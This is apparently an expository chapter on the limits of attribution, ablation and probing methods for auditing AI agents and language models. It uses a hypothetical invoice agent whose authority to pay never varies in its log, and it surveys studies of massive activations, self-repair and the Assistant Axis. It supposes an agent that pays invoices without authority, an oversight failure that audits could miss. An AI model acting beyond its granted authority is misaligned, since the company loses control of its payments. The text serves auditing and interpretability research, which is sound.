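A defender of these methods can reply that they are working as intended. The scores add up to the difference between this invoice's output and the average output in the log, and the match accounts for all of that difference. To give authority a positive score, we would have to either lower the match's score or drop the requirement that the scores add up to that difference.

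This reply is correct, because zero is the right answer to "what explains the differences in this set?", and that is often the question people are asking. For example, a supplier whose invoice the agent refused wants to know how that invoice differed from the ones the agent paid. A list of everything the agent needs in order to pay would make that difference hard to find.

Like a heritability of zero, though, a score of 0 doesn't show that authority is unnecessary. It also doesn't show whether the input was constant, cancelled out or had no effect on the model. An auditor could find out which by checking whether the column varies, but a chart of SHAP values doesn't usually show this.

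### New ways to choose the background and the context

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that the attribution question should determine the background, meaning the reference cases used for comparison. If we want to know why an output differs from a neutral level (by default, the average output), the reference cases should be real observations whose own outputs are close to that level. Unlike the common practice of drawing a random sample, this gives repeated analyses the same reference cases and therefore the same scores.

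The default fits the invoice log badly, since no invoice has an output near 1/2. Hentschel also allows other neutral levels, so the auditor could choose 0, which makes the 500 refused invoices the background. The match then scores 1, but the authority still scores 0 because every reference case comes from the log, where authority never varies. An earlier method that Hentschel discusses, Counterfactual SHAP (Albini and colleagues, 2022), generates artificial reference cases near the point where the decision changes. Hentschel objects that realistic cases are hard to generate when there are many inputs. But artificial cases have an advantage for standing conditions, because one could be a matching invoice without authority.

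The other proposal, *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), uses causal knowledge. It concerns scores that describe how inputs relate to a real outcome, such as whether a patient has diabetes. In its example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. A reading of 125 could come from a diabetic who ate nothing or from a healthy person who ate 100 units. Once we know the reading, a large breakfast is therefore evidence against diabetes, and ordinary conditional Shapley values make it appear to protect against the disease.

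Martin and Haufe correct this by intervening on the other inputs instead of conditioning on them. To score breakfast in the context of the glucose reading, they use a causal graph of which variables affect which to calculate what would happen if somebody *set* the reading to a given value. Setting the reading by hand reveals nothing about the patient, so breakfast correctly scores zero. The causal graph is often hard to obtain.

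The method doesn't help with constants. The score for authority compares the expected payment when we know the agent had authority with the expected payment when we don't. If the agent always had authority, the two are equal. When authority is the context for scoring the match, the method draws its values from the data, where they are all 1. Martin and Haufe also considered setting the scored input by hand, but rejected this because neither input causes the disease in the diabetes example, so both would score zero. In the invoice agent, the inputs do cause the payment, and setting b to 0 would expose the dependence if the auditor had runs without authority to draw on.

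### What complete and linear scores can establish

The scores of inputs that vary, like those of constants, are a weak guide to what a model would do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and *linear*. A method is complete here if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

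Suppose someone uses such scores to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to small or moderate changes in one input, for example that it rises or that it falls. The test's *sensitivity* is how often it picks the second hypothesis when that one is true, and its *specificity* is how often it picks the first when that one is true. Guessing gives a total of 100%, since a coin flip gets 50% on both and always giving the same answer gets 100% on one and 0% on the other. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no test based only on the scores can guarantee a higher total than guessing for all the models under consideration.

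With a single input, completeness fixes the score as f(x) minus the average of f over the background. Two agents might decide from the amount of an invoice alone, and both pay a $400 invoice with probability 0.9. Around $400, the first agent's probability of paying is flat, while the second's rises steeply. If each agent's average over the background is also 0.9, the amount scores zero for both. More generally, we can give the input any score without changing the model near x, by changing it further away.

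The theorem has two assumptions:

- The input can take a range of values around x, and the background includes some values outside the range that the test is about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

A constant input violates the first assumption, because the background has no other values of it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover authority in the log. We don't need it to, because, as we have seen, two agents that agree whenever b = 1 get identical scores for every input, so we can't use any test based on those scores to determine what either agent does at b = 0.

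The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores may be more reliable on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

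Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 analysis of cancer trials that drew the kind of conclusion these results undermine. In it, Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to indicate eligibility rules that "had no effect on the hazard ratio". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on ten pixels of a possible watermark over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The invoice agent's authority is either granted or withdrawn, so one run on a matching invoice with the authority withdrawn would be enough.

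Later work has narrowed the result. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the output alone left open. SHAP values are never informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but they are informative if the user also knows that the tree's depth is below some limit. However, this definition counts only predictions on cases drawn from the data distribution. If every case in the distribution has authority, even an informative explanation may not rule out any pattern of predictions for cases without authority.

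Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond by dropping every axiom except linearity. They prove that for smooth models, any method that is complete, linear and gives zero to ignored inputs stays close to a version of gradient × input, differing by an amount that depends on the model's curvature. They consider this too restrictive. In the simplest version of their method, an input's score is the average output when that input has its actual value and the others range evenly from 0 to 1.

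For a paid invoice, this gives the match and the authority 1/2 each if the agent computes a·b. If the agent ignores its authority, the match gets 1 and the authority still gets 1/2, so the two agents differ only in the score of the match. A constant can now have a positive score, but so can an input that the agent never uses.

Data scientists often average the size of an input's SHAP values over a dataset and discard the input if the average is close to zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function on a ring-shaped set of points for which this fails. One input's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, although the output clearly varies with that input. This happens because SHAP also runs the function on points off the ring, where the function's values can be chosen to hide the dependence.

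To fix this, they shuffle every column of the data independently before computing the scores, so that all combinations of the observed values can occur. If an input then scores zero everywhere, the output doesn't depend on it for any of those combinations, so the input is safe to discard.

But shuffling a column of ones doesn't change it, so authority passes this improved test in the invoice log, and discarding it is safe for every combination of values in the log. If the company then rebuilt the agent to use only the remaining input, the agent would pay every matching invoice, with or without authority.

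## Ablation and patching

Shuffling a column of the log can only give an input values it has already taken. In ablation, the tester chooses the new value and can pick one that never occurred. Researchers can also ablate parts of a model's interior by overwriting the activation of a single neuron or the output of an *attention head*, a component that copies information from earlier words to later ones. The result of an ablation depends heavily on the replacement value.

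### Four replacement values

*Zero ablation* sets the chosen quantity to 0, which tests whether the output depends on having that quantity, provided that 0 means it is absent. *Mean ablation* replaces the quantity with its average over a set of reference cases, which tests whether the output depends on how this case differs from the average. *Resample ablation* replaces it with its value from a randomly drawn case, which tests whether the output depends on which case the value comes from. *Patching* replaces it with its value from the model's run on a chosen contrasting input, which tests whether the difference between the two inputs affects the output through this quantity.

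For an invoice that the agent paid, the four methods give these results:

| Method | Output after overwriting the match | Output after overwriting the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation, using the log | 1/2 | 1 |
| Resample ablation, using the log | 0 half of the time | 1 |
| Patching from a refused invoice in the log | 0 | 1 |
| Patching from a matching invoice without authority | 1 | 0 |

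The original output is 1, so a 1 in the table means nothing changed. The three middle rows take their values from the log, where b is always 1, so they would be the same for an agent that ignores its authority. The top and bottom rows distinguish the two agents. But the bottom row needs an invoice that the log doesn't contain, and the top row depends on how the developers recorded authority. If they had recorded suspension instead, with 0 for "not suspended", zeroing it would change nothing, and the auditor would have to set it to 1.

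In a language model, patching takes several runs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a model that has to continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are":

1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record how strongly it prefers "is" to "are".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one.
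4. Measure how much the preference has changed. This is the component's *indirect effect*.

A component that signals an upcoming verb would have nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it would change almost nothing, even if the model couldn't produce either verb without it. The contrasting input is a foil in Lipton's sense, and patching automatically applies his Difference Condition because copying a value that both runs share has no effect.

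### Averages preserve what the reference cases share

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had to decide which constants to preserve when they studied GPT-2 small, an early language model. They gave it sentences that stopped just before the final name. In one, Mary and John have gone to a store and John gives a drink to somebody, so the model should supply "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. To find out which attention heads were responsible, they removed heads and measured how much the gap between the two scores shrank.

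"Interpretability in the Wild", a study of how GPT-2 small chooses the name that completes a sentence, first used zero ablation and got noisy results. The paper suggests that later parts of the network may depend on a head's average output, so setting that output to zero disturbs them in ways unrelated to names. It therefore replaced the output with its average over a set of reference sentences, which removes whatever varies among those sentences and keeps whatever is constant.

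Every sentence in the task repeats one of its two names, and the model needs to detect this because the answer is the other name. Averaging over these sentences would have preserved the signal that a name was repeated, since they all share it. The researchers therefore averaged over reference sentences with three different names. They used only sentences built from the same template, to preserve the grammar.

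Wang and colleagues chose which constants to break. An auditor who averages over the invoice log also makes this choice, though she may not realise it, because averaging breaks the match and preserves the authority.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration that replacing a value with its average and setting it to zero test different things. A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words), and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. In LLaMA2-7B, a typical number in these lists is about 0.2 in size. A few are in the hundreds or thousands, and Sun and colleagues called these *massive activations*. A text produces at most four of them in this model. They appear in two fixed positions in the list, called *channels*, and only at the first token and the first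 full stop or line break.

The massive activations hardly change from one text to the next. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, about 5.5% of the average. An activation of ordinary size varied by more than its average.

Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations in the layer where they first appear, then let the model continue as normal. They measured average accuracy on five sets of questions and *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

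| | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 |
| Second largest | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | −787.8 ± 8.0 |
| Perplexity on WikiText: original | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| Perplexity: set to zero | infinite | 5,729 |
| Perplexity: set to their means | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| Accuracy: original | 68.95% | 71.94% |
| Accuracy: set to zero | 36.75% | 37.50% |
| Accuracy: set to their means | 68.94% | 71.92% |

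Zeroing four numbers out of millions destroyed the smaller model's ability to predict text. Its accuracy on five question sets fell to about chance, which would be near 40% because three of the sets offer two answers and the other two mostly offer four. But replacing the same numbers with their averages over a separate collection of texts made almost no difference.

Both results are correct, because the model needs a value near 2,557 but not the small variations from text to text. This is internal reliance, like a kitchen scale's dependence on its stored zero point. A researcher who used only mean ablation would have ranked these activations among the least important in the network.

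The invoice agent could have the same structure. In the version that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), suppose the −1 comes from an activation c that an earlier layer sets to −1 for every invoice. Replacing c with its average over the log changes no decisions, but replacing it with 0 makes the agent pay every invoice. If the auditor zeroed c only for an invoice that the agent had paid, the output would go from 1 to 2 and the agent would still pay. She would have to test a refused invoice to see what c does.

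Mean ablation is the better test of whether something carries information about the particular case. Some vision models have extra *register* tokens, which the researchers who introduced them thought collected information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced all register values in every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. The largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%, so the registers apparently stored constants rather than information about the image.

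### What the constants do

Massive activations affect attention. In each attention head, every token distributes a total weight of 1 over itself and the earlier tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, once the massive activations appear, most of the weight goes to the tokens that carry them. An *attention sink* is a token that attracts attention regardless of its meaning.

Sun and colleagues split what a head passes to token k into two parts. If C is the set of sink tokens, pᵢ is the weight that token k gives to token i, and vᵢ is what token i supplies, then

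output at k = Σ(i in C) pᵢvᵢ + Σ(i not in C) pᵢvᵢ

The first sum was nearly identical for every token and similar across texts. The head therefore adds roughly the same list of numbers everywhere, as a bias would. The first token is a convenient place to store this constant because it is the only one every later token can attend to.

To test this explanation, they trained three versions of GPT-2: a standard one, one with an extra token at the start of each text, and one with learned constants built into each attention head. All three performed equally well, but only the one with built-in constants developed no massive activations.

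*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, explains how such a large number becomes a constant. Before each attention step, the model rescales a token's list of numbers to a standard overall size. Suppose two of the 4,096 channels hold 2,557 and −1,507 and the rest hold values of about 0.2. After rescaling, the two large values become 55.1 and −32.5, and the others shrink to about 0.004. A token whose large values were half as big would also end up with 55.1 and −32.5, so rescaling removes almost everything that distinguished the two tokens.

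Rescaling also helps explain why averaging was harmless, because it cancels any change that multiplies the two largest activations by the same factor. In the smaller LLaMA2 model, the standard deviation of each is 5.5% of its mean, as we would expect if they rise and fall together.

Which token comes first hardly matters either. When Sun, Canziani and their co-authors put each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary at the start of a text, 31,887 of them produced massive activations.

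### What later studies confirm and correct

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. They included the special token that normally marks the start of a text, so their figures for LLaMA2-7B differ somewhat from the earlier ones. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to their means |
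|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The mean ablations confirm the original finding that massive activations behave like constants. The claim that these constants are indispensable does not hold for every model, since zeroing them makes Mistral collapse but leaves OPT unaffected. Mean ablation does not distinguish the two models, just as the invoice log does not distinguish an agent that respects its authority from one that ignores it. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict from the activations which models would collapse.

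They also found that building constants into the attention heads doesn't always reduce massive activations. It did in GPT-2, though the model then scored worse on a test of common sense. In a LLaMA model with a billion parameters, the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512. The original explanation may therefore be right for some models and incomplete for others.

A trained model can also depend on something that a model with a different design would not need. Sun, Canziani and their co-authors trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different rescaling methods. One change cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, while perplexity barely changed, from 10.1 to 10.0. Attention sinks remained almost as common, so massive activations are not necessary for sinks, even if they help produce them in standard models.

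Smaller changes can even improve a model's performance. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the massive activations in Qwen3-4B to one layer and confirmed that they stay nearly the same across inputs and later layers. When the researchers masked some of the channels that attention receives, the sinks weakened but did not disappear, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose slightly from 53.8% to 54.3%. Whether a model relies on these constants therefore depends on the size of the change, as with the other kinds of reliance.

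### Damage or use?

In LLaMA2-7B, setting the largest activation to zero moves it 18 standard deviations from its average, to a value it never takes in normal use. We might therefore learn little from the resulting collapse about what the activation normally does, because a network can fail in many ways when its internal values are unlike any that occurred in training.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, discuss this objection as it applies to inputs. In an earlier version, Sara Hooker and colleagues argued that when deleting information lowers a model's performance, we can't tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model, replacing part of the input is unambiguously what changed the prediction.

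They think a different version of the objection succeeds. Training doesn't settle how a model responds to inputs unlike any in its data, so those responses depend partly on its random starting weights and on settings its designers chose. Importance scores computed from such inputs depend on these things too, but people expect the scores to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and we explain each prediction by replacing the word with a placeholder for a hidden word. Every score then depends on how the model responds to a placeholder it never saw in training. If we retrained the model with a different random seed, the scores could change even if it had learned the same things about words.

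Their solution is to train the model on incomplete inputs. For each training example, they add a copy with 50% to 95% of the words removed and the same label as the original. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models much less sensitive to missing words.

Keeping the original label after removing words is reasonable for classifying reviews, since a review with some words missing usually has the same sentiment. It would be a bad idea for the invoice agent, because removing the authority from a paid invoice and keeping the label "pay" would train the agent to pay without authority. Any training case that lacks a standing condition needs the label that is correct without that condition.

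Sun and colleagues had a partial answer to the objection for massive activations. They zeroed the same number of ordinary activations and saw no drop in performance, so zeroing alone isn't harmful. But changing 0.2 to 0 is a far smaller disturbance than changing 2,557 to 0. The later results for OPT and Phi-4 are better evidence that a large disturbance doesn't break every network, because zeroing their massive activations also produced values far outside the normal range, yet the models barely changed. The strongest evidence that LLaMA2-7B uses its massive activations is the analysis of attention, which shows where the constant goes and what it adds. Without that analysis, the collapse would only show that zeroing them breaks the model.

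The objection is weaker for the invoice agent's authority. The log contains no case with b = 0, but there will be one as soon as the company revokes the authority. If the agent met no such cases in training, its response may be an accident of its starting weights, and it would be wrong to say that the agent had *learned* to check. But the company will still get that response, and the auditor wants to know what it will be.

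Replacing values with something other than zero doesn't fully solve the problem either. The mean of the match column is 1/2, but an invoice either matches an order or doesn't. Mueller mentions an example where the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the circle's centre, which they never reach. Resampling one input at a time uses only real values but can combine them in ways that never occur.

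### When either cause would be enough

Ablation can also miss causes for a reason unrelated to constants. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if either throw alone had been removed, so when we test the throws one at a time, neither seems to have caused anything. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, when two or more causes are present and each is sufficient by itself.

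Mueller argues that the same thing makes researchers miss parts of neural networks. We can see how by giving the invoice agent two checks for a match, one that compares the order number (a₁) and one that compares the supplier and the amount (a₂). The agent pays if it has authority and *either* check succeeds. In the log, both checks succeed for the same 500 invoices and fail for the other 500.

For a paid invoice, setting either a₁ or a₂ to 0 changes nothing, because the other is still 1. If we set both to 0, the agent doesn't pay. Ablating one check at a time therefore gives each a score of zero, although the two checks together account for every difference between paid and refused invoices.

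Both checks vary, but adding another 10,000 invoices to the log wouldn't help if the checks always agreed. The auditor needs an invoice on which they disagree, or a test that changes both at once. Authority presents the reverse problem, since a single ablation would be enough but the log never contains the right value.

Shapley values also have the reverse pattern of strengths. They average each input's effect over every combination of the others, so with the log as background, each check gets 1/4 but the authority still gets 0.

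The two problems can occur together. If the agent's instructions and the description of its payment tool both state its authority, deleting one of the statements may change nothing. That wouldn't show that the agent ignores its authority. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point that an intervention with no effect doesn't show that a component played no causal role.

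### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found a form of preemption in GPT-2 small, with a backup that takes over if the main cause fails. A few attention heads, which they called *name movers*, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed these heads, others copied the name instead. These *backup name movers* don't normally do this, so the researchers could not have identified their role by studying only the intact model.

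Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*. Mueller also cites McGrath and colleagues' 2023 description of the "Hydra effect", in which later layers make up for the removal of an earlier one. Self-repair makes the removed part look less important than it was, because the effect of removing it includes the backup's contribution. It also hides the backup, which has no effect until something else fails.

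Preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination. Once researchers find the main cause, they can remove it and search again, and the backup will show up. When two causes act simultaneously, neither shows up in the first search, so researchers don't know what to remove for the second.

Mueller uses a philosopher's example to describe another way to miss a cause. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the hiker survived because of the boulder. Similarly, an invoice could arrive while the agent's authority is suspended. The agent asks a manager because of the suspension, and the manager approves the payment because the agent asked. Yet the suspension didn't cause the payment, since the agent would otherwise have paid the invoice itself. A component can therefore have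 a strong effect on the next step and none on the final output. Mueller recommends keeping some of these components in an explanation, because without them we can't see how the model reaches its intermediate steps.

### Injecting as well as removing

Testing every combination of components is impossible in a large network, so Mueller suggests adding a test that takes less computation. Besides removing a component when it is active, researchers should activate it when it is inactive and see whether the behaviour appears. For the agent with two checks, the auditor would take a refused invoice and set a₁ to 1. The agent then pays, which shows that a₁ matters, and the same test works for a₂.

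Injection has a blind spot of its own. If the agent needs both of two conditions and a case has neither, adding one of them changes nothing. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, work this out for three ways of combining two causes:

| How the causes combine | Remove one when both are present | Add one when both are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | Output changes | No change |
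| Either enough (OR) | No change | Output changes |
| Effects add up (ADDER) | Output changes partly | Output changes partly |

Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of test on GPT-2 small and used the results to classify connections. A connection belongs to an AND if it matters only when they remove it, to an OR if it matters only when they add it, and to an ADDER if it matters in both tests. On the task with Mary and John, the connections in an OR almost always came from components with the same function, as we would expect of backups, while those in an AND usually came from components with different functions.

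This method still depends on the comparison set. The authority is present in every case in the invoice log. Both tests would miss it, because there is no case without it to add it to, and copying it from another logged case doesn't remove it.

Injection can also show what switches on an internal constant. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the input to the layer that creates the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, channel 894 had a value of 8.8 for the first token and no more than about 1 for the others. They then fed the layer random numbers. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest number into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or channel 1742. A single channel controlled the effect in each of the six models they examined. Sun, Canziani and their co-authors had used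 a simplifying assumption about how the layer processes these tokens in their explanation, but Mao and colleagues found that it was approximately true in only one of the six models.

### Has anyone found overdetermination in large models?

Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had found backups and plenty of general redundancy. For example, Wang and colleagues could remove almost any one of GPT-2 small's *MLP layers*, which process each token separately, and the model still did well, but it failed when they removed all of them after the first. But both results could occur if the layers' small contributions added up. Mueller thought additive effects were more common, and single ablations can detect those because each removal does a little damage.

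Newer studies find groups of heads or units in which removing any one does almost no damage. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) examines the ability to copy text in models of four sizes. By the end of training, removing one head no longer gave a clear signal in the two largest models (410 million and 1 billion parameters). The smallest group of heads whose removal destroyed the ability had grown from one or two in small or early models to three in large, fully trained ones. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Disabling it had a negligible effect on predictions because many other units carried the same information. The paper calls this "redundancy, not irrelevance" and recommends removing the information from all the units at once.

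The most detailed evidence comes from *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). The paper identifies six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the model's first choice for continuing "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

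Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts. They measured the change in the model's predictions with *KL divergence*, which is zero when the next-word probabilities stay the same and increases the more they change.

| Neurons removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
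| All six | 4.56 |

The top row isn't exactly zero because the researchers had already switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those six layers. This stopped those neurons from compensating and made the group easier to study, but it also means the figures come from a modified model.

Removing neurons one at a time would have missed all six. This still isn't overdetermination by the strict definition, because no single neuron is quite sufficient. The strongest, in layer 14, leaves a divergence of 0.68 when it works alone. Pairs come much closer. Without the strongest neuron, the neurons in layers 5 and 12 reduce the divergence to about 0.2. The strongest can reduce it to below 0.5 with a partner other than those two. Two separate pairs can therefore each produce most of the effect. This largely resolves Mueller's caveat, and someone who tests one neuron at a time faces the same practical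 problem as in the strict case.

By contrast, removing a single neuron from another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers therefore need to test for redundancy in the specific function they care about.

A simpler search may miss a few redundant parts, and Mueller argues that these omissions may not be random, since networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Audits carry a similar risk. Companies often duplicate their most important checks on purpose, so tests that remove one thing at a time are most likely to miss those checks.

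Finding redundant groups takes a lot of compute because the six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, which make about 3.7 billion pairs and vastly more sets of six. Shilov and colleagues therefore used gradients to pick out influential neurons on 10 million prompts, grouped those that kept appearing together, and ablated only those groups. They never ablated the 17 neurons they called "always on", which were influential on more than a fifth of the prompts, so the results don't show what the model would do without them.

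## Probes and other readings of internal activity

Ablation changes a model's activations to see how the output changes. Researchers can also try to read what the activations contain without changing them. The most common tool for this is the probe, which must be trained on examples with at least two different labels.

### Training a probe

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the agent's activations record the match. She runs the agent on the 1,000 logged invoices, saves the activations of one layer each time, and labels them 1 if the invoice matches an order and 0 if it doesn't. A *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of the activations h and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ:

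p(label is 1) = σ(w·h + c)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant c to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the agent stays fixed. The auditor might train the probe on 800 invoices and score it by the share of the other 200 it labels correctly. She should compare this score with the score from always giving the more common label, which is about 50% here.

Suppose the layer holds only two numbers, h = (2a, 5b). With weights (1, 0) and c = −1, the sum is 1 for every matching invoice and −1 for every other invoice, so the probe labels all of them correctly.

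### Why a constant can't be probed

If the auditor tries the same thing with authority, every label is 1. Any probe whose sum is always positive scores 100%, including one with zero weights that ignores the activations. The weights therefore don't show where the agent stores its authority, although the second number records it perfectly.

A more powerful probe wouldn't help. The *entropy* of a label Z measures how uncertain we are about it in advance:

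H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The match has an entropy of 1 bit because its two values are equally common. The authority has an entropy of 0 because we already know that it is 1. The *mutual information* between the label and the activations is the amount by which seeing the activations reduces this uncertainty:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The mutual information can't exceed H(Z), because the remaining uncertainty, H(Z | h), can't be negative. If H(Z) is 0, the mutual information is 0 whatever the activations are. It is also 0 for an agent with activations (2a, 0), which keeps no record of its authority.

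If one invoice in 1,000 were unauthorised, the entropy would rise to about 0.011 bits. A probe that always output "authorised" would still be right 99.9% of the time. A probe that detected the exception might be responding to another feature of that invoice, such as an unusual supplier.

### Tools that remove what the cases share

Several methods that don't look like probes lose constants for a similar reason. *Principal component analysis* subtracts the average from a set of activations, then finds the directions along which they vary most. In the log, the agent's activations are (2, 5) for an invoice that matches and (0, 5) for one that doesn't, so the average is (1, 5). Subtracting it leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which removes the authority. The auditor could skip the subtraction, but she would then see every other constant too, including any massive activations, and couldn't tell which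 one was the authority.

Another common method subtracts the average activation of one group from that of another. Here the difference between the invoices that match and those that don't is (2, 5) − (0, 5) = (2, 0). Whatever both groups share cancels, much as in Lipton's Difference Condition.

A *sparse autoencoder* splits activations into features without using labels. It approximates each activation vector h as a fixed bias plus a few features, each with a direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that is never negative:

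h ≈ bias + Σ fᵢdᵢ

In a typical version, training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty λ Σ fᵢ, which keeps most features inactive. There are two simple ways to reproduce the log's activations exactly:

| Bias | Features | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | Match, with strength 2a | 1λ |
| (0, 0) | Match, with strength 2a; authority, with strength 5 | 6λ |

Using the bias adds no penalty, so training favours representing the authority there, and a researcher who looks through the features won't find it. Versions that limit the number of active features have the same effect, because a feature that is always active takes up a place that another could use.

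Researchers usually train these tools on varied text, so a condition that is constant in one company's log may vary a great deal in the training data. This is presumably why Ameisen and colleagues' method could include a feature for the quirks of reward models, even though that feature was active in every conversation they tried.

### Comparing the assistant with other characters

To make a constant readable, we can add cases in which it differs. The auditor's test cases, where half of the invoices match and the agent independently has authority half of the time, do this for the two-number layer:

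| | Log | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Information about authority in the activations | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Variance of the first number (match) | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the second number (authority) | 0 | 6.25 |
| First principal component | Match | Authority |
| Average with authority minus average without | Undefined | (0, 5) |

The authority goes from invisible to the largest source of variation, although the agent stores it in the same way throughout.

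Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this approach to a standing feature of real language models. Companies train chat models to act as a helpful assistant, and in ordinary use the models nearly always do. To learn how Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B represent this character, the researchers had them play 275 others, including an editor, a jester, a ghost and a hive.

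The researchers wrote five prompts for each character and asked the same 240 questions with each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per character. Another language model judged whether each response expressed the character, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. They averaged each character's activations over the remaining responses, subtracted the average across all characters, and looked for principal components.

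The first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The researchers then placed the models' default behaviour on this component. It lay 0.03 from the evaluator end, on a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme characters. On the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer extreme.

Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activations for the default assistant minus the average for the characters that the models fully adopted. The axis might represent obeying a prompt to play a part instead of being the assistant, because all of the other characters came from such prompts. The first principal component is good evidence against this, since the researchers computed it only from role-playing responses and it still pointed in a similar direction. The cosine similarity between the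 two, which would be 1 for identical directions, was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model.

Because every character answered the same questions, the comparison still cancels out anything they all shared with the assistant, such as the fact of replying to somebody. The assistant character also isn't perfectly constant in normal use. For example, long conversations with an emotionally vulnerable user can cause a model to drift away from it.

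Comparing models also widens the set. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a model given extra training with the same neuron in the original version, to find the neurons behind behaviours that the extra training had introduced. Even a trait that is always present in the retrained model can differ between the two models, so this comparison doesn't require a prompt that switches the trait off.

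Once researchers have a direction, they can apply it to cases where the property never varies. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies directions found with one set of contrasting examples and applied unchanged to another. The auditor could likewise use the direction (0, 5) from her test cases to read the authority of each logged invoice. But if a direction depends on the prompt used to find it, as the paper's title suggests, one taken from artificial invoices may not work on real ones.

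### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Even if the auditor can read the authority from the activations, she still doesn't know whether the agent acts on it, since an agent that pays regardless could have the same two numbers in this layer. Researchers have written much more about whether a model uses the information in its activations than about constants. The auditor needs more varied cases to detect a constant, but to establish that the agent uses the authority, she needs to change the activations and see what it does.

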